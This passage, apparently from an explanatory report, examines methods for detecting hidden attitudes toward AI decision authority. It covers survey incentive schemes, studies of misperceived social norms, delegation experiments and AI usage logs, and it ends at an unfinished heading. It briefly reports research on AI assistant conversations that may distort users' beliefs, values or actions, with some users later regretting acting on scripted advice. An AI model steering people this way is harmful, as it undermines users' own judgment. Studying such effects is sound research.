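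The third question helps to explain why people might conceal their views. People change their answers to hide their views only if they think someone prefers a particular answer, and 70% of this hospital's staff expect their colleagues to disapprove of accepting AI decisions. If only 10% expected disapproval, hidden support of 9 points would be harder to explain. Staff might then be worried about a different audience, such as patients, or the estimate might be wrong.

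A doctor can also believe that half her colleagues privately accept AI decisions and still expect them to criticise anyone who says so. She would learn nothing new from a published anonymous poll, and she would have the same reason to keep quiet.

### A bonus for predicting a survey result

The simplest scheme pays people for accurately predicting a percentage that researchers have measured. The hospital could ask, "What percentage of your colleagues said yes to the question about appointment dates?" and pay $20 to everyone whose guess is within 3 points of the result. The money gives people a reason to think about their answer instead of typing 50. In their review of misreporting, Bursztyn and colleagues cite experiments in which payments narrowed the gap between what supporters of different parties believed about unemployment. In another experiment, on beliefs about COVID-19, payments had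 no such effect.

The best guess depends on the payment rule. A nurse might think there is a 60% chance that the survey result is 20% and a 40% chance that it is 40%. If she gets a fixed bonus for coming within 3 points, she should guess 20%, the more likely figure. If the bonus shrinks with the square of her error, she should guess 28%, the average of the two figures weighted by their chances. Researchers who want this average should therefore use the second rule, if respondents can follow it. Both rules assume that people trust the researchers to pay and care enough about the money to think about their answers.

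Neither rule reveals private attitudes if guesses are scored against answers to a direct question. Suppose the nurse knows that 31% of her colleagues privately accept AI decisions but only 22% will say so. She wins the bonus by guessing 22%, not 31%. A bigger bonus only gives her a stronger reason to predict what people will profess.

The hospital could use the result of a list experiment instead. But the list in the earlier example had a standard error of 4.3 points, so even if the true share were exactly 31%, the result would be more than 3 points away almost half the time. Someone who knew exactly what her colleagues thought would often lose. A hospital with a good concealed estimate also already knows how many staff privately accept AI decisions, so the guesses would only add whether the staff know it too.

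### A bonus for matching the most common judgement

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to measure what people think others consider appropriate. It defines a social norm as a shared perception of how appropriate each possible action is, so its questions are about actions rather than opinions.

The hospital could describe a head of department who has to choose one of the four levels of AI authority for routine appointments. Staff would rate the social appropriateness of choosing each level as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The hospital would then pick one level at random and pay $10 to everyone who gave it the most common rating. The payment is meant to keep people's own opinions out of their answers, so a doctor who would happily let the AI make the final decision should still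 rate that choice "very inappropriate" if she thinks most colleagues will.

Krupka and Weber convert the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them. Suppose 10% of staff rate AI decisions with a right of appeal as very inappropriate, 30% as somewhat inappropriate, 45% as somewhat appropriate and 15% as very appropriate. The average is −0.10 − 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15, or 0.10, which indicates slight approval.

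In Krupka and Weber's experiment, 199 people rated ways of dividing $10 between a decision-maker and a stranger. In one version, the decision-maker started with all the money and could give some away. In the other, each person started with $5 and the decision-maker could give or take. An $8–$2 split in the decision-maker's favour got an average rating of −0.44 when it meant giving $2, but −0.67 when it meant taking $3. The researchers then had other people make these choices with real money, and the ratings helped predict how behaviour differed between the versions. Across several such experiments, people were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate.

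Small differences in how a doctor defers to an AI system could matter in the same way. Staff might think it is fine for her to approve all two hundred of the software's dates with one click, but wrong to let them go out without looking, even though the patients would get the same dates.

The method assumes that a shared norm exists and that people use it to guess each other's ratings. The payment rule doesn't guarantee this. If everyone expected everyone else to tick the first box, doing so would earn the payment. Krupka and Weber left out a "neutral" rating because it would have been an obvious choice for people trying to match each other.

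A norm about AI decisions may not exist yet. In the experiment with the $10, when the decision-maker kept at least half the money, more than half the participants nearly always gave the same rating. If people chose at random among the four ratings, each would get about 25% of the answers. If only 30% of the hospital's staff gave the most common rating, an average near zero would mean there is no settled norm, rather than that people are indifferent.

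The result can also depend on whose judgement people have to match. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, got similar ratings from decision-makers, recipients and people with no stake in the money. But Krupka and Weber cite Burks and Krupka's study of a real firm, where financial advisers and their supervisors had different norms about how to treat clients. A hospital should therefore pay doctors to match doctors and managers to match managers, or the result may describe a norm that neither group has.

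### The Bayesian truth serum

The first two schemes pay people for statements about others. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) instead pays people for their own opinions, which nobody can check. As Bursztyn and colleagues summarise it, the scheme rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Each employee answers the question about appointment dates and also predicts what share of staff will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k then earns

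score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so predictions of 5% and 45% have a geometric mean of 15%. The yⱼ are the respondent's own predictions, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive weight that the researchers choose.

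The first term rewards surprisingly common answers. Suppose 30% of staff say yes, and everyone predicted 15% yes and 85% no. Each person who says yes scores ln(0.30/0.15) = ln 2, or 0.69, and each person who says no scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19.

The second term rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for someone who predicted exactly 30% and 70%, and negative for everyone else. With α = 1, it is −0.07 for a prediction of 15% and 85%. If anyone said yes, it would be negative infinity for someone who predicted 0% yes, so the survey has to exclude that prediction.

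It may seem that people should choose whichever answer they think will be surprisingly common, rather than the one they believe. Prelec showed that, under certain assumptions, these are the same answer. Suppose all staff initially think that acceptance is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. A nurse who accepts AI decisions treats her own view as a small piece of evidence, so she now considers 40% twice as likely as 20%. A clerk who rejects them considers 20% somewhat more likely. If everyone else answers honestly, they can expect the following from the first term:

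| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, who accepts AI decisions | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Clerk, who rejects them | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Both do better by telling the truth. The proof assumes a very large group of people who start with the same beliefs, use their own view as evidence in this way, and care only about their expected score. It also assumes that everyone else is honest. If all staff said the opposite of what they thought, and expected the others to do so too, they would earn the same as if they all told the truth.

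The scheme also doesn't conceal anyone's answer. The nurse's advantage from honesty is about 0.11, so if the hospital pays $10 per unit of score, she gains about $1.10 by saying yes. That may be enough to make a bored respondent think harder, but not to make a doctor risk her reputation with the head physician. Researchers would need to combine the payment with anonymity, and then they couldn't easily tell which had made people more honest.

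### Two explanations for the Chicago survey

A survey of students' AI use shows how ambiguous second-order beliefs can be. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, but students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. Ling and colleagues concluded that many students were hiding their use. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said he thought the true share was much closer to 90%, though he couldn't be sure without records from students' computers.

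With 338 students, the 60% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But if 90% is the share of peers that students thought used AI, the numbers fit several different truths. The table assumes that no one falsely claimed to use AI:

| True share who use AI | Users who denied it | Overestimate of peers' use |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 30 points |
| 75% | One in five | 15 points |
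| 90% | One in three | None |

The question's wording may allow an even simpler explanation. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, 90% of the students said they believed the average student on campus used AI. If 60% of students use AI, a typical student does use it, and every student could honestly and correctly say so. The University of Chicago Department of Computer Science argues that the two figures should match on average because the students and their peers are the same population. That is true if students estimated a percentage, but not if they answered yes or no about a typical student.

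The answers about frequency are harder to dismiss. The largest group of students said they used AI on zero or one day a week, while the median estimate of their peers' use was four to five days. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the largest group may contain well under half the students, but the difference is big enough that students were probably either hiding their use or misjudging their peers.

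Ling and colleagues tried to find out which by asking another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. They mostly pointed to shame or fear of looking incompetent, but one student thought that only a small group relied on AI for coursework and made others think most students did. These explanations are second-order beliefs too. Students who overestimate how many of their peers use AI would conclude that the other students were lying. Imas also mentions seeing ChatGPT open on laptops all over his classroom, but the same sight could have led students to overestimate how common AI use was. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate their peers' drinking and drug use.

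Students elsewhere have reported more AI use. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that over 80% of students at a selective US college used it academically. *Research paper* (2026), a blog post about a survey at an unnamed university, reports that 84% used generative AI at least weekly in spring 2026. The lower Chicago figure is consistent with underreporting, but the colleges, dates and questions all differ.

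A second measurement of actual use would show whether students were overestimating their peers' use or hiding their own. The researchers could compare students' answers with usage records, if students agreed to share those records, or put a crosswise question to another 338 students, which would give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points. An estimate near 60% would mean that students were overestimating their peers' use, and one near 90% would mean that they were hiding their own. If one in ten students answered at random, a true 90% would show up as about 86%, still far from 60%. Students should also estimate how many of 100 peers use AI, with a bonus for accuracy based on the usage records. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's account mentions such a bonus.

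Imas expects the gap to reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, with people claiming more use for themselves than for their colleagues. Testing this would be useful because a general tendency to overestimate other people's AI use would produce the same gap everywhere. But the questions in both settings are about using AI rather than giving it decision authority, and a student can ask a chatbot for help every day and still want a human to mark the exam.

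### Saudi men's views of women working

Ling and colleagues took a gap between people's own answers and their guesses about others as a sign that people were misreporting their own behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found the same kind of gap but concluded that people were wrong about others. Their conclusion is better supported, because they also checked people's own answers with a list experiment.

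The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and held sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. The men answered on their own phones, with every other chair facing backwards so that neighbours couldn't see their screens. The local survey company had the men's names but not their answers. The researchers received the answers with only the last three digits of each man's phone number. They also asked about the minimum wage and unemployment insurance to make the main topic less obvious.

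In these conditions, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About three-quarters guessed too low. The average error was modest, at about 7 points, or two men in 29. It was 6.7 points among men who agreed and 11 points among those who didn't. Careless guessing may explain some of the underestimation, since a true share of 87% leaves much more room to guess too low than too high.

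The researchers repeated the survey online with about 1,500 men across the country, and 92% of them underestimated the level of support. 82% agreed with the statement when asked directly, and a list experiment with half the sample estimated agreement at 80%. A list experiment of that size is imprecise, so the direct answers could be biased by several points, but nothing suggests that most of the professed support was fake. The men's guesses about what others truly thought were very similar to their guesses about how others would answer, so they didn't seem to think other men were lying in the survey.

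The men apparently misjudged each other because they didn't talk about the subject. In another survey, most men said they very rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives. Those who often did misjudged other men's views only slightly. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a similar error from 1968, when most white Americans greatly overestimated other white people's support for racial segregation.

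An anonymous direct question already comes close to measuring private attitudes, so the small difference between 82% and 80% doesn't show what these men would say to a neighbour. Likewise, if hospital staff trust the survey but stay silent in meetings, a list and an anonymous direct question will both give about 31%, and the hospital will wrongly conclude that there is no hidden support. To find that support, the hospital would have to compare the anonymous answers with answers that colleagues can see.

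#### What changed when people learned the true figure

The researchers showed a random half of the men in Riyadh how many in their session had agreed. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the survey company called the men to ask whether their wives had looked for work.

In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in malls for 20% more pay. It first told a random group of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home.

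| Outcome | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who signed their wives up | 23% | 32% |
| Wives who applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wives who interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Women who chose the job in malls | 18% | 33% |
| Women who turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The increase in sign-ups came from men who had underestimated support. The information had no effect on the others, which is good evidence that it worked by correcting a mistaken belief. The results for wives are weaker because they rely on husbands' reports by phone, and about a quarter of the men gave no usable answers. The number of wives with a job outside the home did not increase significantly.

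The researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again afterwards, so some may have changed their minds rather than just felt freer to act on views they already held. Among the 65 men who had opposed women working, sign-ups rose by about 11 points, which could be due to chance, persuasion or a wish to conform.

A hospital could run a similar experiment by telling a random half of its staff the result of an anonymous survey, then letting everyone choose whether the AI system sets dates for their own patients. But Saudi men learned that a large majority supported women working, whereas staff who had guessed 15% would learn that the true figure was 31%, so supporters would still be in the minority. A correction that reveals a majority is probably more likely to make people speak up, and perhaps to set off a wider change.

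### Climate policy in the United States

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, found much larger errors than those in Riyadh. They asked 6,119 US adults to estimate public opinion on climate change, and compared the estimates with national polls from the same year that used the same survey company and policy descriptions.

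| | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Support renewable energy projects on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Uninformed guessing can't explain all of this. Many estimates were around 50%, which is what people tend to say when they have no idea. But a mixture of accurate answers and 50% guesses would average above 50%, and these averages are well below it. Many people must have thought that supporters were a minority.

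Uninformed guesses would cause a bigger problem for rare views about AI. Only 3% of Americans are open to AI making diagnoses on its own. If half of a sample knew this and the other half guessed 50%, the average estimate would be 26.5%, and it would look as though people greatly overestimated acceptance. Researchers should look at the whole distribution of guesses, not only the average.

The actual shares in the climate surveys come from direct questions, so people's exaggeration of their own support could explain part of the gap. To explain all of it, people would have to overstate their concern or support by 23 to 37 points. In the list experiments that Blair and colleagues combined, direct questions gave estimates averaging 12 points higher than the list method did where researchers expected false claims.

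The error also appears outside the United States. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, analysed a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people thought only 43% were. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on correcting such beliefs as mixed, with the best results where the gaps are large. They also gave language models data on each country, including people's own willingness to pay. The best model predicted the average perception with an error of about 5 points, roughly as well as an ordinary regression. Anyone using a model this way for AI authority would first need a survey to check it against.

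Sparkman and colleagues note that perceptions of public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, especially if opinion has changed recently and policy hasn't. A similar but shorter lag could occur with AI. Hospital staff may judge their colleagues' views by what those colleagues said when the software arrived, even if many have since changed their minds.

### Projecting one's own view onto others

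People tend to assume that others share their views, which psychologists call projection or the false consensus effect. In the climate survey, Republicans, who are less likely to support the policies, estimated support to be 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats did. The Saudi men who opposed women working underestimated support for it by more than the men who favoured it did.

Projection is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows nothing else about her colleagues should treat her own view as evidence about theirs, and the truth serum relies on people doing this. Projection also can't explain on its own why supporters and opponents alike underestimate support. A simple model of a person's guess shows why:

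guess = (1 − w) × m + w × own view

Here m is a belief that everyone shares about how common acceptance is, w is the strength of projection, and a person's own view counts as 100% if they accept AI decisions and 0% if they don't. Averaging over everyone gives

average guess = (1 − w) × m + w × true share

In this model, the underestimate comes from m. Stronger projection brings the average guess closer to the truth, although it pushes the two groups' guesses further apart. If w were 1, supporters would all guess 100%, opponents would all guess 0%, and the average would be exactly right.

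At the hospital, where the true share is 31%, m = 11% and w = 0.2 would produce the average guess of 15%. Staff who accept AI decisions would then guess about 29%, and staff who reject them about 9%. Both groups would guess too low, but those who reject AI decisions would be much further off.

These guesses would be a poor substitute for asking people about their own views. The average guess, 15%, is 16 points below the true share, while the direct question's 22% is only 9 points below. The guesses also don't reveal which individuals are hiding their views. A doctor who says no but guesses 29% may be hiding her own acceptance, or she may work with people who talk about theirs.

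Researchers can estimate what people privately think from their guesses about others only if people strongly project their own views onto others or know each other's views well. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a success by Galesic and colleagues (2018), who improved election predictions by asking people how their social circles would vote. Radiologists who discuss their software every day may judge each other's views of it just as well, but staff at a large hospital probably won't when they are guessing about people they have never met.

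## Comparing stated acceptance with actual use and delegation

All the methods so far depend on people answering questions. A hospital can also look at revealed use, meaning what people do with AI systems when their choices have consequences or leave a record. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) points out that much research on delegation captures stated preferences, which may not match what people decide in a live task.

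How people use AI is not a direct measure of their private attitudes toward it, so when their use differs from what they say, concealment is only one possible explanation.

### Linking an answer to a choice

The most informative comparison uses the same people and the same decision. At the hospital, it could work like this:

1. Researchers ask the 200 doctors and clerks who set appointment dates whether it is acceptable for an AI system to set the dates of routine appointments, if patients can ask staff to change them.
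2. Each of them then chooses whether the AI system will set the dates for their own patients next month, and the hospital does what they choose.
3. A university team links each answer to the choice through a code number, and doesn't show the hospital either one.

The offer has to give the AI the same authority as the question described. If the offer also lets a clerk check the dates every morning, people may accept it because the AI has less authority. Everyone should also have to make an active choice. If the AI sets the dates for anyone who doesn't opt out, people who never opened the email will count as having delegated.

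People asked about AI before they choose whether to use it may choose whatever fits their answer, and people asked afterwards may adjust their answer to justify the choice. Researchers can randomise the order or leave a few weeks between the question and the choice. The same audience should see both the answer and the choice, because freelancers in Almog's study used AI less when an evaluator could see that they used it.

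Here are some invented results:

| | Handed over the dates | Kept the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it acceptable | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Did not | 65 | 75 | 140 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Thirty percent of people called the practice acceptable, and 50% did it. Linking each person's answer to their behaviour shows that 65 people (32.5%) handed over the choice of dates without calling this acceptable, and 25 called it acceptable but kept the decision. Stated acceptance predicts behaviour only weakly here: 58% of those who called the practice acceptable handed over the choice, compared with 46% of the others.

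### Bounds when nobody can link the records

Often researchers have only the totals, perhaps from a poll and a separate usage log. The totals still limit how many people do something without calling it acceptable. Let a be the share who call it acceptable and u the share who do it. Then

smallest possible share = u − a, or 0 if that is negative

largest possible share = u or 1 − a, whichever is smaller

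With a = 30% and u = 50%, between 20% and 50% of the population engage in the practice without calling it acceptable, which is 40% to 100% of those who engage in it. The share is 20% if everyone who calls the practice acceptable also engages in it, because they account for 30 of the 50 points. It is 50% if none of them do, which is possible because 70% of the population don't call the practice acceptable.

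Totals for smaller groups can narrow the range. Suppose half of the 200 people are doctors, of whom 10% call the practice acceptable and 60% do it. The other half are clerks, of whom 50% call it acceptable and 40% do it. The share who do it without calling it acceptable is then 50% to 60% for doctors and 0% to 40% for clerks, so for everyone together it is 25% to 50%.

These bounds assume that both totals are correct and describe the same population. If they came from separate samples of 1,000 people each, the lower bound of 20% would have a standard error of about 2 points. Some people may also conceal their acceptance. If a list experiment showed that 39% privately found the practice acceptable, the share who do it without privately accepting it could be as low as 11%. Hidden support could then explain some, but not all, of the gap between use and professed acceptance in this example.

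### What each kind of record measures

Evidence about behaviour comes mainly from three sources:

| Source | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation experiment with real stakes | Whether people hand over a decision when researchers fix the alternatives and the payment | Whether they would hand over a decision that matters more to them |
| Usage log | How often people let an AI system act in ordinary life | What they thought of it, and whether they had a choice |
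| Costly political act, such as signing a petition | Whether people will spend time or give up anonymity for a public demand | The views of people who care less or think that signing is pointless |

### Experiments in which people hand over a decision

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report the results of ten die rolls that they watched privately. Participants earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on up to 6 cents. In the second of four studies, with 801 people, one group had to report the rolls themselves. The others could delegate all ten reports to a machine, and about half did.

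The machine had more discretion in some groups than in others. Some people had to specify what it should report for each roll. Others chose example data to train it, or turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial came closest to handing over a decision, because people set only the goal. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when they used the dial or training data, since both made it easier to cheat without explicitly telling the machine to, but the delegation rate was about 50% for all three methods.

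People's stated preferences were less favourable. In the two later studies, participants did a task themselves and also wrote instructions for human and machine agents. One study used the die-roll task, for which 390 people gave instructions, and the other used reporting income for tax. The journal version, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that 74% in each study said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future. We can't subtract the remaining 26% from the 50% who delegated, because the two figures come from different people, and those in the later studies had already tried delegating. They had also delegated to humans, so some may dislike delegating to anyone.

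*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a group experiment with a similar contrast. Groups had to reach a shared goal or risk a loss, and they succeeded more often when their members left the decisions to software agents. Yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather make the decisions themselves. The review suggests that this may be because the gains were very unequal. If so, participants disliked how the gains were shared rather than having software decide.

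#### Delegation without concealment

People's statements can also differ from their choices when they have nothing to hide. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked US adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them from similar pairs. One agent received a person's instructions, and another received only the person's earlier choices. Participants also chose from the new pairs themselves, so the researchers could check how often each agent matched their choices.

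The 267 people in the analysis earned $12 on average, including $5 for taking part. Each person's bonus depended on one of four sets of choices, drawn at random. AI agents had made three of the sets, so everyone faced a 75% chance that an AI's choices would determine their bonus. Participants could choose which agent made one of those three sets but couldn't refuse to delegate, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people delegate voluntarily.

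The agent given the earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for the agent given written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words, because instructions that an AI wrote from the same information worked about as well as the choices. A doctor who writes "a human should always decide" and then delegates half her appointments may likewise have described her preferences badly.

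Most people picked the agent they believed was more accurate, but the share who picked the one that served them better wasn't significantly above 50%. A doctor may hand over a decision because she overrates the software, or keep it because she underrates it, without having any view about who should have authority.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct were much more likely to let it decide. They revised these beliefs by only about half as much as the evidence justified. If software improves quickly, people could keep refusing to delegate because they still have the old version in mind.

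In a delegation experiment, researchers can separate the effect of expected accuracy from the wish to stay in charge by telling people how accurate the AI is and varying that figure. Suppose 60% of the hospital's doctors keep a decision when the AI is right 70% of the time, and 25% still keep it when the AI is right 99% of the time and they are right 90% of the time. If they believe the figures and earn more for correct decisions, those 25% are giving up money to stay in charge. Researchers could then measure how much control is worth to these doctors by offering them a rising bonus to hand over the decision.

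### The Hiroshima study of self-driving cars

*Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021), a study from Hiroshima University, seems to show that people accept AI authority more than they say. Participants showed an aversion to AI when asked about it directly, but none when the researchers used an indirect method. The first experiment had 529 participants, mostly students at universities in Asia and South America, plus 82 people recruited through social media.

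The indirect method compared ratings of human and AI drivers, without using lists or coins or concealing anyone's answers. Participants saw up to 15 scenes in which a car couldn't avoid a crash and the driver had already chosen which group of pedestrians to hit. They rated each decision from one star (total disagreement) to five (total agreement). One random group read that the driver was human, another read that it was an AI, and a third rated some of each. Because the scenes were the same on average, a lower rating for the AI would indicate a bias against it.

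The AI's decisions scored 0.10 stars higher, with a standard error of 0.08, so there was no sign of a penalty. Even people who had rated both kinds of driver, and so could compare them, gave the AI only 0.10 stars less, a difference that could be due to chance.

Each participant was then asked directly to rate their agreement with one statement, such as "It is acceptable that autonomous cars are allowed to make ethical decisions", or the same statement about experienced drivers. Agreement was 0.66 stars lower for the cars (standard error 0.09).

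#### Did people answer for society?

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko argue that people who answer the direct question partly report what they think society wants. To test this, they randomly gave participants one of three wordings:

| Start of the statement | Agreement for AI, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| No introduction | −0.80 stars |
| "Regardless of what society may think, according to your personal opinion" | −0.38 stars |
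| "Regardless of your personal opinion, according to society" | −0.82 stars |

Asking for a personal opinion reduced the penalty by 0.42 stars. Asking what society accepts made almost no difference compared with the plain statement. The researchers express this as a weight λ:

plain answer = (1 − λ) × personal view + λ × society's view

The plain answer is 0.42 stars below the personal answer and 0.02 above society's, so λ = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.02), or about 0.96. Taken literally, this means that people who read the plain statement reported almost only society's view. When the researchers excluded participants who gave unexpected ratings in three check questions, λ rose to 1.10. A weight can't exceed 1, so the estimate is clearly noisy.

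A more serious weakness is that participants who rated human drivers got the same three wordings, but the analysis pools their answers and estimates an effect of wording only for AI. An appeal to "your personal opinion" might make people agree more with any statement, including one about human drivers. The 0.42 stars would then be weak evidence about AI. A proper test would compare the gap between AI and human drivers under the personal wording with the same gap under the plain one. With 528 answers spread over six versions, and ratings that typically vary by about 1.2 stars, that comparison would have a standard error of roughly 0.26 stars, so the study was probably too small to show whether the wording affects ratings of AI differently.

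Even if the explanation is right, it accounts for only about half of the penalty. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko suggest that people may also resist a change from the status quo, and may mind AI decisions less once the technology is in place. In a second experiment with 563 people, the researchers told some participants that a government was introducing AI decisions in cars. When participants could vote on the plan first, their ratings of the AI were 0.28 stars higher in Japan and the United States and 0.22 lower in Bolivia and India. But everyone rated only AI drivers, and only by the indirect method, so the experiment can't show whether resistance to change explains the direct answers.

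A simpler explanation is that the two methods measured different things. The star ratings measured whether people thought the car had made a good decision, while the direct question measured whether they thought cars should be allowed to make such decisions. A nurse could agree with every date the software picks and still want a clerk to pick them, so her two answers would differ even if she were completely candid.

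The direct answers may not have been candid, though. Students had to give a name, student number or email address to be eligible for a prize of about $20. In interviews after early trials, some people who had given odd ratings admitted answering untruthfully because they were afraid of being monitored. This gives some reason to suspect that people aren't fully candid about AI, but the study doesn't measure hidden support, because neither method concealed individual answers.

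### What usage logs show

Logs from AI companies cover far more people than any experiment, and they include decisions that matter to users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values.

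The closest category to decision authority is what they call action distortion potential, in which users largely delegate actions that involve their values. An AI model graded each conversation:

| Level | What the user does |
|---|---|
| None | Stays in charge, or gets help only with low-stakes or technical tasks |
| Mild | Asks for direction on minor decisions but keeps authority |
| Moderate | Regularly delegates some significant decisions or actions |
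| Severe | Hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers studied 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential in more detail. If those were all such cases in the sample, they made up about 0.9% of it. Users typically asked what to say to a partner or an employer and accepted a complete script. On the four levels of authority, the AI was only advising, because the user had to send the message. But a user who asks for the next line fifty times and sends each one unchanged has kept little more than a nominal role.

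The risk was highest for personal decisions. Counting all three types of distortion, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 5% in healthcare and wellness and under 1% in software development.

These rates don't measure how often people let AI decide, because Sharma and colleagues set out to find possible harm and their rates leave out most ordinary delegation. A programmer who lets Claude make every technical choice counts as "none", and so does someone who leaves a restaurant booking to it. Sharma and colleagues also point out that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily harmful.

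In the logs, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They did so much less often than average when they had acted on the AI's advice and the conversation showed signs, such as expressions of regret, that this conflicted with their values. The researchers found such signs in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. They consider this a minimum, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the AI. Someone can therefore approve of the AI's role when asking for a script and reject it a day later.

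#### Letting an agent act without asking

Programming tools show more directly how much authority people give AI, because users can choose whether it has to ask for permission. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it carry out every step without approval in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users give it more freedom. Letting the agent work without approval is close to the second level of authority, where the AI decides unless a person objects, because a user who is watching can interrupt.

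The difference between new and experienced users may reflect growing trust, more ambitious tasks or a better product. It may also arise because people who dislike giving an agent much freedom stop using it, leaving the more willing ones in the data. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and find out why some of them stop.

A later usage report from Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports average use of 20 hours a week, half a normal working week, but we can't tell from hours of use who chose the tool or who would have preferred to work without it.

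#### The limits of a developer's own data

The share of conversations that involve delegation can differ from the share of people who delegate. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each, and 100 of the 10,000 conversations involve delegation. Those 100 could come from ten people who always delegate or from 100 people who each did so once. The share of people who delegate could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the 1% rate per conversation can't be used in the bounds calculation. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so their analysis doesn't show what share of people delegate.

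The grading is also imprecise. Over 95% of the AI model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The model also made some odd mistakes, such as flagging conversations in which users had told the AI to call them "Master" as cases of users treating the AI as a master.

Anthropic's customers aren't a random sample of the public, and people who refuse to use AI don't appear in the logs. Anthropic supplied both the conversations and the models that graded them. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so other developers can repeat the analysis on their own data, but outsiders can't check the original conversations.

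Trends are also hard to interpret. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have begun to delegate more, but the kind of person who leaves a rating may also have changed. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

### Why use is not endorsement

The simplest reason is that people may have no choice, like the workers in the Rutgers survey whose jobs require them to use AI. A log would look the same for a clerk who follows orders as for one who welcomes the software.

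Convenience can have a similar effect. If it takes one click to accept the software's dates and an hour to set them by hand, people may accept dates they would rather have set themselves. The hospital could measure this by giving a random half of its staff an equally quick way to set dates by hand. If 35% of that group delegate, compared with 50% of the other staff, convenience accounts for 15 percentage points of the delegation rate.

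People may also delegate the work but keep the final say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a human stayed involved, supervised it or had final authority. People who expected to save money wanted more automation, and those who thought it would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less. If someone lets an agent plan a trip and then approves the booking, a log may show that the agent did nearly everything, although the person made the decision.

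Finally, a person may use AI and still favour a rule against it for everyone. Imagine ten companies that can each save $10,000 by letting software reject job applicants. Every company that does this costs all ten companies $2,000 each, because good applicants give up on the industry. A manager who uses the software therefore gains $8,000 for her own company, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each company saves $10,000 and loses $20,000, so all ten would be better off under a ban. All ten managers could therefore use the software and sincerely support banning it.

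Not using AI is equally ambiguous. A doctor who never lets software set a date may object to the practice, or her department may not have bought the software.

### Petitions as a test of stated opposition

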